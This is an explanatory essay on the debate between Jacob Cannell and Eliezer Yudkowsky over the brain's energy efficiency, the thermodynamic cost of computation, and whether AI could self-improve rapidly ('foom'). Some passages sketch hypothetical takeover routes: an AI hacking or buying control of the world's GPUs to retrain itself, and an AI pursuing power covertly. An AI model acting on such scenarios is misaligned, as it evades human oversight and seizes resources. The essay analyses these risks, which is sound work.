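Cannell had already argued in *Brain Efficiency* that once a machine matches an efficient brain, better hardware can add little to an intelligence explosion. But a machine that used more power than a brain could match a person well before its hardware neared the physical limits. Cannell's own estimate of a kilowatt per agent would leave room for a hundredfold gain in energy efficiency before the machine reached the brain's ten watts, which is large but far short of a millionfold.

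In 2023 Cannell added evidence from the chip industry. He argued that if the brain were a million times less efficient than physical limits allow, chips should have overtaken it long before they stopped improving. But he said the chipmaker TSMC was approaching the smallest circuits it could make, and the brain still used less energy. A commenter answered that an industry can stop improving far from any physical limit, as airliners stopped getting faster at a tiny fraction of the speed of light.

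The full argument of the two April posts runs as follows:

1. To become far more intelligent, an AI must get more intelligence from each calculation, more calculations from each joule or dollar, or more joules and dollars.
2. It can't get much better hardware in days. New GPUs take months or years to produce, and nanotechnology would offer no shortcut, because cells are already about as efficient as practical nanomachines can be.
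3. It can't get a millionfold gain by rewriting its program either. Intelligence depends mainly on how much computation goes into training, and evolution and AI researchers have arrived at the same general method.
4. Each round of self-improvement therefore takes another, larger training run, and the world's stock of GPUs limits how fast the AI can finish it.
5. Capability will probably rise over years. Other AIs, and people using them, will improve in the meantime, which makes it harder for one AI to outrun everybody else.
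6. An AI trained on human writing learns to think much as people do, so an alien and hostile mind is not the default.

In *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom 2* Cannell put the first step into a formula. He measured intelligence, I, as the mutual information between the actions an agent could take now and the states of the world it will later observe. Roughly, this is how much of the future depends on the agent's choices. Predicting the consequences of those choices takes computation, so

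I = min(s × e × E, s × d × M).

Here s is intelligence per arithmetic operation, e is operations per joule, E is energy, d is operations per dollar and M is money. The smaller of eE and dM sets the limit, because an AI can't use spare electricity if it can't pay for the chips. A millionfold rise in I requires a millionfold rise in some combination of these factors. Cannell thought most of the uncertainty was in s, the efficiency of the software.

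### How long a round of self-improvement would take

The second post's main addition was a calculation of how fast an AI could retrain itself on existing hardware. Cannell first estimated the computation a brain performs while a person grows up. He assumed 10¹⁴ synaptic operations a second, or perhaps 10¹⁶ on a GPU, which processes every connection whether or not a spike has arrived. Over 32 years, about 10⁹ seconds, that comes to between 10²³ and 10²⁵ operations. GPUs fetch data far more slowly than they do arithmetic, so he raised the range to between 10²⁴ and 10²⁶ for an artificial network.

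He estimated that training GPT-4, which OpenAI had released a month earlier, took about 10²⁵ operations, in the middle of that range. This matches his forecast in the first post that human-level AI would need roughly as much training compute as GPT-4, and that superintelligence would need far more.

Cannell estimated from Nvidia's revenue that fewer than a million high-end GPUs existed. At 10¹⁵ operations a second each, a million GPUs would perform 10²¹ operations a second, or about 9 × 10²⁵ a day. He assumed that each further level of capability takes ten times the computation of the last. The table shows what those figures imply for an AI that has seized all the GPUs.

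| Operations to train a human-level AI | Run for the first level above human | Run for the second level | Run for the third level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | 3 hours | 1 day | 12 days |
| 10²⁵ | 1 day | 12 days | 4 months |
| 10²⁶ | 12 days | 4 months | 3 years |

Cannell wrote that the case needing the least computation might allow three levels in a week, but his figures allow only two. In every case each run takes ten times as long as the one before, so progress slows down, whereas in Yudkowsky's compound-interest argument it speeds up. But Cannell's calculation assumes that the software doesn't change. If the AI found a way to train the next level with a tenth of the computation, the slowdown would disappear.

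Cannell thought a foom of this kind would require four unlikely things to happen together. The AI would need the money or hacking skill to take over a large share of the world's GPUs for at least a day. It would need a huge design advantage over other teams' existing work. Training spread across the planet would have to work about as well as training in one place, since otherwise each round would take 10 to 100 times longer. And human-level AI would have to require no more than about 10²⁴ operations. Cannell, who headed a GPU rental market and so was in a good position to judge, estimated that only about a tenth of the GPUs were available to rent and that renting all the flagship models would cost over a million dollars an hour.

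He also listed developments that would make him take foom more seriously: signs that the lower compute estimates were right, breakthroughs in decentralised training, a much larger rental market, or a faster Moore's law. The stock of chips has since grown. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* puts the combined speed of all deployed AI chips at about 2 × 10²² operations a second, twenty times Cannell's figure. At that speed, the twelve-day run would take about 14 hours.

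### Why a better program would not be enough

Yudkowsky expected an AI to find large gains by rewriting its own code, but Cannell thought code mattered much less than the computation spent on training. He held that intelligence rests on one general method, in which neural networks approximate Bayesian inference, the updating of beliefs on evidence. If a network is flexible enough, its capability depends on the amount of training. He described the human brain as an ordinary primate brain with about ten times the training computation, with a factor of three from its size, another factor of three from a longer childhood, and a little from adjustments. In his view, that increase was enough for language, and OpenAI's success in scaling up its GPT models seemed to confirm the pattern.

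A commenter objected that a more efficient method might remain undiscovered, much as Byrnes did about the brain's circuits. Cannell agreed that this was possible and said that current networks were probably not the final design. But he thought a dramatically better one was unlikely after evolution's long search, and that the odds fell with every year that researchers failed to find it. He compared the situation to the Atari, an old games console, saying that programmers exhausted its potential long ago and that no engineer, however clever, will get it to run a modern game engine.

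Yudkowsky's example of a software leap was AlphaZero, which surpassed all human knowledge of Go after about a day of playing against itself. Cannell replied that Go is a tiny world that a small, fast network can model completely, so most of a brain's capacity is wasted on it. He argued that the real world is so complex that larger networks keep predicting it better, and he expected the cost of training to hold AIs back there. When a commenter pointed to Dota 2, a far more complicated video game that AI had also mastered, Cannell said that an ordinary processor can simulate that world too, and suggested driving a car as a fairer test.

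The jump from apes to humans was the most obvious precedent for a foom. Cannell accepted it as one but thought it could happen only once. Language let people pass on what they had learned, while every ape had to start again, and he saw no further step of that kind for AI. Several commenters suggested some, such as copying a trained mind exactly or adding capacity to it after training. Cannell granted that digital minds would have advantages like these but didn't think they would cause a foom.

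Readers can't check some of Cannell's evidence on software. He wrote that he couldn't reveal all of it because looking for it was much the same as looking for the design of a human-level AI. He had found "potential for perhaps a few OOM [orders of magnitude] improvement here or there", but thought an AI would need most of that just to become powerful. One commenter replied that Cannell had privately described at least one source of a foom-like jump and left it out for intellectual property reasons.

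### Whether an AI would be alien

Yudkowsky had written that two AI designs might be less alike than a person and a petunia. Cannell answered with the idea of distillation, in which engineers train one network on the inputs and outputs of others until it imitates them. Human writing records the outputs of human brains, so he regarded a language model trained on the internet as a partial copy of human minds. He argued that the number of possible strange minds wouldn't matter if training reliably produced humanlike ones. He claimed to have predicted that such models would share human quirks, and pointed out that they can write poems, struggle to multiply large numbers and respond to flattery.

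Commenters doubted that imitating someone's mistakes requires thinking like them, and one noted that models also fail in ways no human does. Cannell said that distillation defeats Yudkowsky's argument that AIs will be unsafe by default, but doesn't show that they will be safe by default.

### What the second post conceded

In his first post, Cannell had treated Yudkowsky's half-a-million figure as a plain blunder, but in the second he allowed that it could be read in two ways. Yudkowsky might have meant that a practical computer could do the brain's work on a millionth of the energy. Ten watts divided among 10¹⁴ synaptic operations a second is about 600,000 electronvolts each, so a millionfold saving would leave roughly 1 electronvolt for reading a stored value, multiplying by it and writing a new one. Cannell thought that was impossible for a conventional computer. Yudkowsky might instead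 have meant the limit for a reversible computer. Cannell agreed with the number on that reading but thought it didn't help the doom argument. He still believed that Yudkowsky had meant the first.

He also toned down his confidence after publication. In an early copy of *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom 2*, which a podcast turned into audio, he called a fast foom "unlikely", and in the later text he called it "possible but unlikely". He added a passage accepting that sudden foom would be the most dangerous scenario, because humanity would get only one try at making the AI safe. His main hope was to test new AIs in simulations first, as governments now test nuclear weapons, but he saw little sign that the world was preparing to do so.

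### What he expected instead

The first post opens with Yudkowsky's prediction of likely extinction, and Cannell then says he found Yudkowsky's model "substantially incorrect". At least one reader took him to be dismissing the danger altogether. Cannell explained in the comments that he put the chance of doom at perhaps 5 to 10 per cent, against more than 50 per cent for Yudkowsky, and agreed that AI was the dominant risk. The reader suggested saying so near the start. Habryka wanted a narrower title so that people wouldn't hope for an answer to Yudkowsky's more general claim. The post does say that AI is dangerous, but only near the end, after Cannell's criticism of Yudkowsky.

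Cannell called it obvious that AI would far surpass people, mainly because AIs can run faster on much more power, though other readers thought he was denying that it ever could. He calculated that GPT-4 had learned ten thousand times faster than a person, since it had probably absorbed over a hundred human lifetimes of text in about three months. He also calculated that a gigawatt power station could eventually run 100 million AIs at ten watts each.

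Cannell objected specifically to the idea of an overnight takeover. If matching one person takes ten GPUs and ten kilowatts, and overpowering humanity takes the equivalent of ten billion people, the AI would need 100 billion GPUs and 100 terawatts, which was out of reach in the near term. A millionfold gain in efficiency would cut this to 100,000 GPUs and 100 megawatts, so he thought Yudkowsky's case depended on such a gain. One commenter thought the equivalent of ten million people would be enough, but that would still have taken 100 million GPUs, a hundred times as many as Cannell believed existed.

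For his long-run forecast, Cannell relied on the economist David Roodman's model of world economic growth, which he took to predict a singularity in 2047 (elsewhere he said around 2048). In this model, the growth rate rises as the economy gets bigger. The simplest such equation is dy/dt = y², whose solution, y = 1/(T − t), rises smoothly and becomes infinite at time T. So the transition that Cannell called smooth still ends in extremely rapid change. He expected growth to start looking strange by the late 2020s. He disagreed with Yudkowsky mainly about whether a single AI would leap ahead of everyone else.

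Cannell didn't expect humans to stay in charge either. He thought an AI seeking power would do better to work covertly than to kill people, because it would still need them for cheap, capable physical labor long after it had taken most of the better-paid intellectual jobs. If AI did cause human extinction, he thought it would probably do so by gradually outcompeting people economically. He told readers they would likely die when they could no longer afford the technology needed to keep them alive.

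## Yudkowsky's case that the brain wastes most of its energy

Yudkowsky made his claim about the brain's energy use in a single paragraph of *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, to support his broader claim that a good enough designer could build a mind that uses less computation than a human brain. Cannell disputed the energy figure. Whether it is right depends mostly on what one synapse accomplishes when a spike arrives, which the two men never agreed on.

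### The passage and its setting

In the essay, Yudkowsky attacked a 2020 report by Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, who used estimates of the brain's computing power to forecast when transformative AI would arrive. *Biological Anchors*, a review of the quarrel on the blog Astral Codex Ten, gives her forecast as a 10 per cent chance by 2031 and a 50 per cent chance by 2052. Yudkowsky expected transformative AI sooner and thought her method worthless. He wrote most of the essay as imaginary conversations with people who had made similar forecasts.

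The paragraph on energy appears in a conversation set in 1988 with the roboticist Hans Moravec. From his study of what the retina computes, Moravec estimated that the whole brain performs about 10¹³ operations a second. He predicted human-level AI for about 2010, when he expected supercomputers to reach that speed. Yudkowsky tells him that someone who really understood minds could build one with less computing power, and an invented heckler called Humbali asks how Yudkowsky can be confident of that.

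Before he discusses energy, Yudkowsky argues that a fast machine can imitate a thousand simultaneous steps by doing them one after another, but a slow machine with many parts can't always do the reverse. A typical neuron fires at most about 200 times a second, so the brain has to do in parallel some work that a fast chip could do more efficiently in sequence. He adds that precise parts can imitate noisy ones far more easily than the other way around. Neurons could add two 16-bit numbers exactly, but they would need more synapses than a chip needs transistors.

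Yudkowsky then compares the brain with ATP synthase, the enzyme that makes ATP, the molecule most cells use as fuel. The enzyme assembles ATP using the energy of hydrogen ions flowing through a membrane. Yudkowsky says that it may be close to 100 per cent efficient, and that it is over 1.5 billion years old and a bottleneck for all of life's chemistry. Brains, by contrast, pump thousands of ions in and out of each stretch of nerve fibre after every spike. He concludes, without showing how he got the number, that the brain's computation is about half a million times less efficient than the thermodynamic limit for its temperature, or about two millionths as efficient as ATP synthase.

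The comparison with ATP synthase mixes two kinds of efficiency. The enzyme moves energy from one store to another, so its efficiency is the share that ends up in the ATP. A computer doesn't store energy in its answers, and a brain or ordinary chip turns all the energy it uses into heat. The only way to rate a computer's efficiency is to divide the least energy its task needs by the energy it uses, but Yudkowsky doesn't specify the task in his paragraph.

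### From wasted energy to wasteful software

Yudkowsky argued that evolution had had a very long time to improve ATP synthase, which nearly everything alive depended on. Neurons are younger and, by his figure, far less efficient. The brain's "software for general intelligence" is much younger still, so he thought it could not be even 1 per cent efficient. He accepted that the brain might do some important computing he had overlooked, but he thought it would be bizarre to learn that no algorithm could be more efficient than the brain's.

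Waste in individual cells is only circumstantial evidence about the brain's software, because a circuit can send few unnecessary signals even if its cells waste energy on each one. Rewiring circuits may also have been easier for evolution than replacing ions, because every nerve cell inherits its membrane and pumps from older cells.

A commenter under the essay compared DNA copying, which evolution has refined for about a billion years, with the human brain, which it has refined for about 100,000. Cannell answered that the human brain's layout has existed in mammals for about 100 million years. If he is right, evolution has had a thousand times longer to refine that layout than the commenter supposed, though language and abstract thought may still be too recent to have benefited.

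Others told Cannell that he had missed the point, because Yudkowsky's main claim was that a mind could run on fewer operations, and energy was a side issue. Cannell replied that Yudkowsky had chosen to support that claim with a specific energy figure, and had stated the figure twice.

### The exchange in the prize thread

In April 2023 Yudkowsky commented on *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell's Brain Efficiency*. He said he had skimmed *Brain Efficiency* without checking its numbers, and it didn't seem to pass a simple sanity check. About 10,000 molecules of neurotransmitter, the chemical that crosses the gap at a synapse, carry each spike across. The cells then have to pump those molecules back, along with the thousands of ions that pass the signal on. Each of these movements is irreversible. Yudkowsky couldn't see how such a system could be within three orders of magnitude of maximum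 efficiency.

Cannell told Yudkowsky to start from what the synapse does. When a spike arrives, he said, the synapse multiplies the signal by a stored connection strength at low precision and writes back an adjusted strength. It also amplifies the signal enough to push it further along the cell. An analogue device needs many charge carriers to do this, because otherwise noise would drown out the result.

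Yudkowsky wrote that this did not explain how thousands of irreversible movements per spike could be within one order of magnitude of the limit. Cannell said that a synapse would seem wasteful to anyone who thought it merely combined two single bits, but that this view was easy to refute. Yudkowsky replied that Cannell had not explained why the synapse's supposedly complicated work needed a "10,000-fold redundancy" of molecules and ions.

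Another participant asked Cannell whether he meant that the exact number of molecules mattered, so that pumping one more ion did about one bit of useful work. Cannell didn't commit to that. He listed what a synapse has to store and update, and said that this takes a certain amount of work however one builds the device.

Finally, Yudkowsky objected to Cannell's statement that an 8-bit analogue multiplication needs about 100,000 carriers, calling it "utterly wack". Cannell retreated to his claim that the brain makes reasonable trade-offs, and their argument about synapses ended. spxtr, who was giving up a separate argument with Cannell, then quoted three of Yudkowsky's comments as another case of Cannell failing to address a point.

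That is a little unfair to Cannell, who gave an answer in his first reply but did not spell it out. In his account, the precision comes from the large number of molecules, and removing three quarters of them would lose one bit of it. Those molecules are redundant only if the brain doesn't need that much precision or if there is a way to get it using less energy.

### Working the example both ways

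Suppose that 100,000 ions cross the receiving membrane when a spike arrives, which is the number of carriers that Cannell thought a true 8-bit multiplication requires. A sodium ion loses roughly 0.1 electronvolts on its way in, so those ions use about 10,000 electronvolts. If all they accomplish is to set one bit, the least energy for the job is the Landauer limit of 0.018 electronvolts, and the synapse uses

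10,000 ÷ 0.018 ≈ 560,000

times the minimum. That is very close to Yudkowsky's half a million, although he may have reached his figure some other way. If only 10,000 ions crossed, the synapse would still use 56,000 times the minimum, far outside his three orders of magnitude.

If the same ions instead perform an 8-bit analogue multiplication, Cannell's minimum is 6,600 electronvolts, and the synapse uses only one and a half times as much. The two calculations differ only in the operation the synapse is assumed to perform.

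However, the brain uses about 600,000 electronvolts for each synaptic event, and the ions at the synapse account for a small part of that. The table compares both amounts with several views of what one event achieves.

| What one synaptic event achieves | Least energy | 100,000 ions at the synapse use | Whole brain uses, per event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erases one bit, at the Landauer limit | 0.018 eV | 560,000 times as much | 35 million times as much |
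| Switches one reliable bit, by Cannell's estimate | 1 eV | 10,000 times | 600,000 times |
| Multiplies at 5-bit precision, analogue | 100 eV | 100 times | 6,000 times |
| Multiplies at 8-bit precision, analogue | 6,600 eV | 1.5 times | 90 times |

Yudkowsky's figure therefore allows the whole brain to achieve more than one bit per event. A ten-watt brain half a million times less efficient than the Landauer limit would do the equivalent of about 7 × 10¹⁵ useful erasures a second, or roughly 70 per event.

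In *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation*, DaemonicSigil worked backward from the brain's power use, which he assumed to be 20 watts. A brain using that much power at the Landauer limit would have to erase about 600 kilobytes a second at each synapse, which he thought absurd. Spikes reach a synapse about once every two seconds, so each spike would have to account for more than a megabyte of erased data.

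Yudkowsky made his better argument, against analogue calculation itself, in the comments under his own essay. He asked why anyone should assume 8 bits of precision and, if the brain does need them, why evolution shouldn't be faulted for using a method that takes 2¹⁶ particles. "Optimally doing something incredibly inefficient is incredibly inefficient," he wrote. A digital circuit can hold an 8-bit number in eight places, and DaemonicSigil put the theoretical minimum for a digital 8-bit multiplication below a third of an electronvolt, although no ordinary circuit comes near that.

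Cannell replied that 8 bits was only a benchmark to show how little 100,000 electronvolts could do. He thought most synapses were probably smaller and used less energy, and that most of the energy went to sending signals along fibres. This defence is weaker than the one in his post, where the 8-bit multiplication sets the minimum energy for synapses. If most synapses work at lower precision, the gap between the energy they use and the energy they need is larger.

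### What measurements of synapses show

Yudkowsky and Cannell argued mainly from general principles, but neuroscientists have measured some of the quantities in dispute. Bartol and colleagues, whose 5-bit figure Cannell cited, reconstructed a piece of rat hippocampus from electron microscope images and looked for pairs of synapses that joined the same two cells at neighbouring points. Both synapses in such a pair have received the same signals, so they should have the same strength, and any difference in their sizes shows how imprecisely synapses store strength. The differences were so small that the full range of sizes could hold about 26 distinguishable strengths, or about 5 bits (log₂ 26 ≈ 4.7). Samavat and colleagues (2024), in *Synaptic Information Storage Capacity Measured with Information Theory*, applied a different statistical method to the same part of the brain and found between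 4.1 and 4.6 bits.

If 100,000 ions cross for each spike, a 5-bit synapse uses about a hundred times Cannell's own minimum energy for analogue multiplication. The measurements also cover only the strength a synapse stores, which a single spike delivers much less exactly because neurotransmitter release is partly random. At many synapses in the cortex, most spikes release none. The brain can recover precision by averaging over many spikes or synapses, but one precise operation then takes many events, and Cannell counts each event separately.

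Some evidence supports counting more computation per synapse. Sarpeshkar (1998), in *Analog Versus Digital*, notes that synapses also filter signals over time and adapt to them, which takes a digital computer a fair amount of work. He left these functions out because the gap between nerve tissue and 1990s electronics was too large for them to affect his conclusions. They matter more in a comparison of a synapse with the physical minimum, but nobody in the thread estimated how much they would add.

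Measuring the energy used per bit of information avoids having to decide whether a synapse multiplies. Simon Laughlin, Rob de Ruyter van Steveninck and John Anderson did this in the blowfly's eye, and reported in *The Metabolic Cost of Neural Information* (1998) that sending one bit across a chemical synapse uses about 10,000 molecules of ATP. Each molecule supplies about half an electronvolt, so sending a bit uses around 5,000 electronvolts, or 280,000 times the Landauer limit. That is within a factor of two of Yudkowsky's figure, although it comes from a fly and covers only sending information, which may not be all that a synapse does.

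The whole brain looks less efficient than its synapses because it uses so much energy to move signals. Attwell and Laughlin's energy budget for rodent grey matter assigns about 47 per cent of signalling energy to spikes and 34 per cent to the receiving side of synapses. William Levy and Victoria Calvert separated communication from computation more sharply in *Communication Consumes 35 Times More Energy Than Computation in the Human Cortex* (2021), estimating that the human cortex uses about 3.5 watts of ATP energy on communication and only about 0.1 watts on computation. They measured a neuron's computation by the information it gains from adding up its inputs, and found it about 10⁸ times less efficient than physics allows. This gap is larger than the one Yudkowsky claimed, mainly because a neuron may receive thousands of transmissions before it fires once.

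The 0.1 watts is also the bottom of Cannell's range for the minimum power synapses need. If both estimates are right, the cortex computes almost exactly at the physical limit. Cannell's minimum is more likely too high, since it assumes 8 bits where the measurements found fewer than 5.

The evidence on fibres is more favourable to Cannell. Thinner fibres would save energy and space, but according to Scientific American's *Faster, Smaller, Better*, they already seem to be nearly as thin as they can be. So evolution may have come close to the best possible fibre that works by opening ion channels. Yudkowsky's objection was that a well-designed computer wouldn't use ion channels at all.

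### Which computers the figure refers to

*Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* argued that Yudkowsky had meant the limit for conventional computers. Yudkowsky hadn't mentioned reversible computing, and he had blamed the waste on pumping ions, which Cannell thought would be irrelevant in a comparison with an exotic superconducting machine. Cannell added that the paragraph would have weakened Yudkowsky's own argument if Yudkowsky thought the brain was efficient by conventional standards, and that he wasn't the kind of writer to do that.

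ATP synthase, which Cannell also offered as evidence for his reading, is better evidence against it. The enzyme is efficient because it works almost reversibly, and it can run backwards, using ATP to pump hydrogen ions. Yudkowsky used it as his standard, so he wasn't thinking only of machines that waste all their energy.

The number doesn't fit a fully reversible computer either. The physicist Bennett showed in 1973 that a computation need not erase anything, so computation as such has no fixed minimum energy above zero. The brain would then use infinitely many times the minimum, not half a million times. A finite figure makes sense only if one counts a certain number of erased bits and assigns each an energy of kT ln 2.

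Yudkowsky's comments under the essay suggest that he meant the best computer anyone could design, whether or not it resembled a brain or a present-day chip. He wrote that such a machine would send signals as one or two photons down an optical fibre, and that comparing this with ions crossing a membrane was enough to show that biology had not built an optimal computer. Cannell objected that optical parts are too bulky. That may rule out replacing the brain's short connections with light, but it doesn't show that Yudkowsky had misunderstood the physical limit.

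One critic told Cannell that his strong conclusions about doom required the brain to be near the limits of computation in general, not just those of conventional computers. In *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation*, Cannell answered "No I do not", and compared Yudkowsky to someone who predicts that a coming bomb test will set fire to the atmosphere. He evidently thought it was up to Yudkowsky to show that unconventional computers would matter in practice.

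### Whether Yudkowsky was out of his depth

Cannell said that Yudkowsky didn't seem to understand the Landauer limit, didn't seem to know that synapses perform analogue multiplication, and lacked a good model of the energy that wiring needs.

The first part is mostly wrong. Half a million is defensible if the standard is kT ln 2 per bit, and Cannell accepted the number three days later when he allowed for the reversible reading. DaemonicSigil replied that he still didn't understand why the figure had led Cannell to think Yudkowsky didn't know the subject. Yudkowsky did make one mistake about the limit when he wrote that every ion crossing a membrane must use at least the Landauer energy. The limit applies to erasing bits, and an ion pushed by a small enough voltage can cross using less. A sodium ion entering a nerve cell does lose more than the limit, so the mistake hardly affects his estimate.

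The rest of the charge is fairer as a criticism of how Yudkowsky argued. He didn't say what a synapse computes, and without that one can't say how much energy it wastes. He admitted that he hadn't checked Cannell's numbers. He also ignored the possibility that a signal has to be large to travel any distance along a fibre.

Some experts had reached a similar view of the brain before the dispute began. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert* (2020), Wolpert, a physicist, says that a neuron uses very complicated machinery to send a single bit along a fibre, and that he expects this to be very far from the theoretical limit. Michael Frank, who specialises in reversible computing, a field Cannell dismissed as tiny, takes a similar view. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Dr. Michael Frank* (2020), he describes neurotransmitter release, the travelling spike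 and the flow through ion channels as highly dissipative, and contrasts them with engineered signals that travel at the speed of light and lose very little energy. Neither gives a figure in those remarks, and both are talking about signalling rather than thought as a whole.

Cannell's objection was originally narrower than the charge suggests. In a comment on the 2021 essay, he told Yudkowsky that he probably wouldn't have commented if Yudkowsky had been less certain and had thought the brain was most likely one to three orders of magnitude from the limit. Yudkowsky's sanity check in the prize thread was meant to show that the gap must be more than three orders of magnitude.

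## The least energy a reliable computation can cost

Cannell's minimum energy for the brain depends on two estimates: about 1 electronvolt for a reliable bit and about 6,600 electronvolts for an 8-bit multiplication. In *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation*, DaemonicSigil argued that physics allows about 0.02 electronvolts for the bit and less than 0.32 for the multiplication. He was right about the physical limits, but Cannell's estimates are reasonable for machines that discard the energy in their signals, as brains and ordinary chips do.

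### Holding a bit and erasing it

Cannell's 1 electronvolt is the height of the barrier that keeps heat from flipping a bit. He assumed a computer loses all that energy each time it erases the bit, so a reliable erasure would use about 50 times the Landauer limit.

DaemonicSigil accepted that the energy barrier was needed but argued that its energy didn't have to be lost, since a computer could recover most of it when it no longer needed the bit. Only kT ln 2 has to end up as heat, even if the computer must erase the bit very reliably. A commenter under *Brain Efficiency* made the same objection.

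DaemonicSigil also checked the paper by Michael Frank that Cannell had cited. Frank equates the bit's energy with the heat it releases, but only as a temporary assumption in one section, and he explains in the next that a computer can recover part of the energy. Cannell replied that the later section is about hypothetical reversible computers, and complained that DaemonicSigil had discussed only one of the four papers Cannell relied on.

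The other three papers support Cannell more, though less than he claimed. Landauer's 1961 paper puts the minimum heat at around kT for each irreversible step, then examines the errors made by two simple devices. Even with unlimited time to settle, a device leaves some bits in the wrong state, and the share of wrong bits falls exponentially as the energy difference between the states grows. Victor Zhirnov and his co-authors use the same exponential for a binary switch. Ralph Cavin and his co-authors arrive at roughly 1 electronvolt for practical devices. One reader couldn't find that number in their paper and learned from the thread that they give 0.5 electronvolts for wiring and 1.7 for memory.

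Cannell took these results as a limit on any physical bit, because every bit, whether a domino or a charge on a wire, divides a system's states into two groups. DaemonicSigil pointed out that Landauer had called his devices "representative" and had not proved that every other device must lose as much energy.

Cannell's reading does match how engineers build chips. Aimone and Misra, who study computers modelled on the brain, wrote in 2023 that engineers typically run transistors at energies many orders of magnitude above the Landauer limit to make each device reliable.

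### How a reliable erasure can use so little energy

DaemonicSigil first became suspicious of the factor of 50 because of a calculation about erasing many bits together. Suppose that a device treats 100 bits as one system, and gives every pattern except 100 zeros an energy E. If the device exchanges heat with its surroundings for long enough, the chance that it ends up holding 100 zeros is

1 / (1 + (2¹⁰⁰ − 1) e^(−E/kT)).

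For a failure rate of 10⁻¹⁵, E must be about 104 kT for the 100 bits, or 1.04 kT per bit, which is one and a half times the Landauer limit. A device that erased a single bit in the same way would need about 35 kT to be equally reliable, most of it a safety margin that 100 bits can share. Building a device that responds to 100 bits at once would be hard, but the calculation shows that physics doesn't require reliable erasure to use 50 times the Landauer limit per bit.

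He then looked for a way to erase one bit at a time, and published the results in *Time and energy costs to erase a bit*. In the post, a bit is represented by a particle that can be in one of two states. To erase the bit, the device gradually raises the energy of one state until the particle has almost certainly left it. Raising a state takes energy only if the particle is in it. As the state's energy rises, heat from the surroundings makes the particle increasingly likely to have jumped to the other state, so the device rarely has to lift the particle far.

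If the device raises the state slowly enough, the chance that the particle is still there at height x is 1/(1 + e^(x/kT)). The average energy needed to reach a final height E is therefore

∫₀ᴱ dx / (1 + e^(x/kT)) = kT [ln 2 − ln(1 + e^(−E/kT))].

At a height of 4.6 kT, the erasure fails once in a hundred tries and uses 0.683 kT. Raising the height to 35 kT cuts the failure rate to less than one in 10¹⁵ and increases the energy used to 0.693 kT, a rise of less than 2 per cent.

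Cannell had said that kT ln 2 applies only with infinite time or at a useless error rate of 50 per cent. He is right about time, because an erasure reaches exactly kT ln 2 only if it is infinitely slow. His 50 per cent figure comes from treating kT ln 2 as the height of a barrier, since e^(−ln 2) is one half. The formula above instead gives a 50 per cent error rate at E = 0, where the device has done nothing.

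The slow erasure has no barrier to protect the bit beforehand, so DaemonicSigil simulated a version that does. It has four states in a row: the outer two represent 0 and 1, and the middle two start at high energy and form the barrier. The device lowers the middle states and raises the outer ones, which moves the particle inward from whichever end it was on. The particle can then hop freely between the middle states, so it no longer records the bit. The device finishes with the slow erasure already described.

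He assumed that the particle moves to a state of equal or lower energy at a rate of at most one jump per time τ, and that jumps to higher states are exponentially rarer. His results were:

| Procedure | Average energy | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Erase a bit that has no barrier | 0.79 kT | 139 τ |
| Move a particle from one state to another | 0.15 kT | 374 τ |
| Erase a bit behind a barrier by Landauer's method | about 20 kT | not stated |
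| Erase a bit behind a barrier by the four-state method | 0.81 kT | about 1,200 τ |

The four-state method uses about 0.021 electronvolts, 17 per cent above the Landauer limit, with an error rate of 10⁻¹⁵. Landauer's method uses much more because it lifts the particle over a barrier that is still raised.

The four-state method is slow, which would be a serious problem if a processor had to wait for every erasure. DaemonicSigil proposed sending unwanted bits to a separate part of the machine, which he called the radiator, where many devices could erase them in parallel while the processor kept computing. He also thought better timing could shorten the procedure considerably, because his simulation changed the energies linearly.

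### Cannell's objections to the simulation

Cannell objected that DaemonicSigil had calculated an average energy over many erasures, while a computer has to erase each bit reliably. Cannell was confusing how much energy an erasure uses with whether it succeeds. The energy varies from one erasure to the next, but only about one erasure in 10¹⁵ fails.

Cannell also thought that the simulation left out most of the energy. He argued that other particles, held in place by barriers of their own, have to raise and lower the states. Moving a barrier therefore means moving another bit, which the computer must either keep track of or spend 40 kT of energy to erase. DaemonicSigil answered that the states go up and down in exactly the same way every time, so the movement contains no information and leaves nothing to erase. Cannell's objection would also apply to Landauer's own method, which raises a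 state too.

DaemonicSigil's example of such a mechanism was a spinning wheel with electric charges fixed around its rim. As each charge passes the particle, it raises or lowers the energy of the nearby states. If the bearing is good enough, only the interaction with the particle slows the wheel. Cannell replied that the wheel would have to lose about 40 kT to push a bit out of a stable position, and that at best it moves bits around without erasing them. He wanted a design for erasing a bit in a computer's memory on command. DaemonicSigil suggested using the command signal to control whether the particle sits close enough to the wheel to be affected, but they didn't agree on whether that would work.

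Cannell's strongest evidence was Frank's statement that any reliable, irreversible device at room temperature must lose about 1 electronvolt per operation, whatever its technology, "full stop, end of story". Cannell told DaemonicSigil that beating that figure would deserve publication.

Frank answered this himself in a comment under the post, by December 2025. He said he had been describing conventional designs, which erase bits by discarding the signal energy. In theory, more complicated procedures can come closer to kT ln 2, though they generally take longer. He added that most analyses of such procedures leave out the energy needed to operate the controls, which can be substantial. Only a detailed study of a specific mechanism, he said, could show whether a low figure is realistic. He also told anyone interested to read the existing research on erasure first, so DaemonicSigil's result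 was probably less novel than Cannell had suggested.

Frank's comment removes the main support for treating 1 electronvolt as a universal minimum. He also identifies the weak point in the simulation, which sets the energy of each state directly without including the machinery that would do this. The wheel is a counterexample to the argument that such machinery must create new bits to erase, but it doesn't show how much energy a real wheel would lose.

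Experiments confirm the basic physics on a small scale. *Wiping data will cost you energy* (Johnston, 2012) reported the first measurement of the heat from erasing a single bit. Physicists used a laser to create two energy wells and tracked a tiny bead as it flipped between them. This setup is very different from a memory chip, and if it were a computer, Frank's question about the controls would also apply to the laser.

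### Multiplying two 8-bit numbers

The two estimates of the minimum energy for a multiplication differ by a factor of about 20,000. Cannell's 6,600 electronvolts is the energy of the 65,536 charge carriers that his formula requires for 8-bit precision. DaemonicSigil replied that physics doesn't require a computer to multiply with analogue quantities. A digital multiplier starts with two 8-bit numbers, so it never needs to erase more than sixteen bits. At 0.02 electronvolts each, that comes to 0.32 electronvolts.

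He also considered whether the brain needs the noise in its analogue signals. If it does, he argued, the energy required would be lower, because a machine can gain energy by taking in a random bit from its surroundings, the reverse of erasing one.

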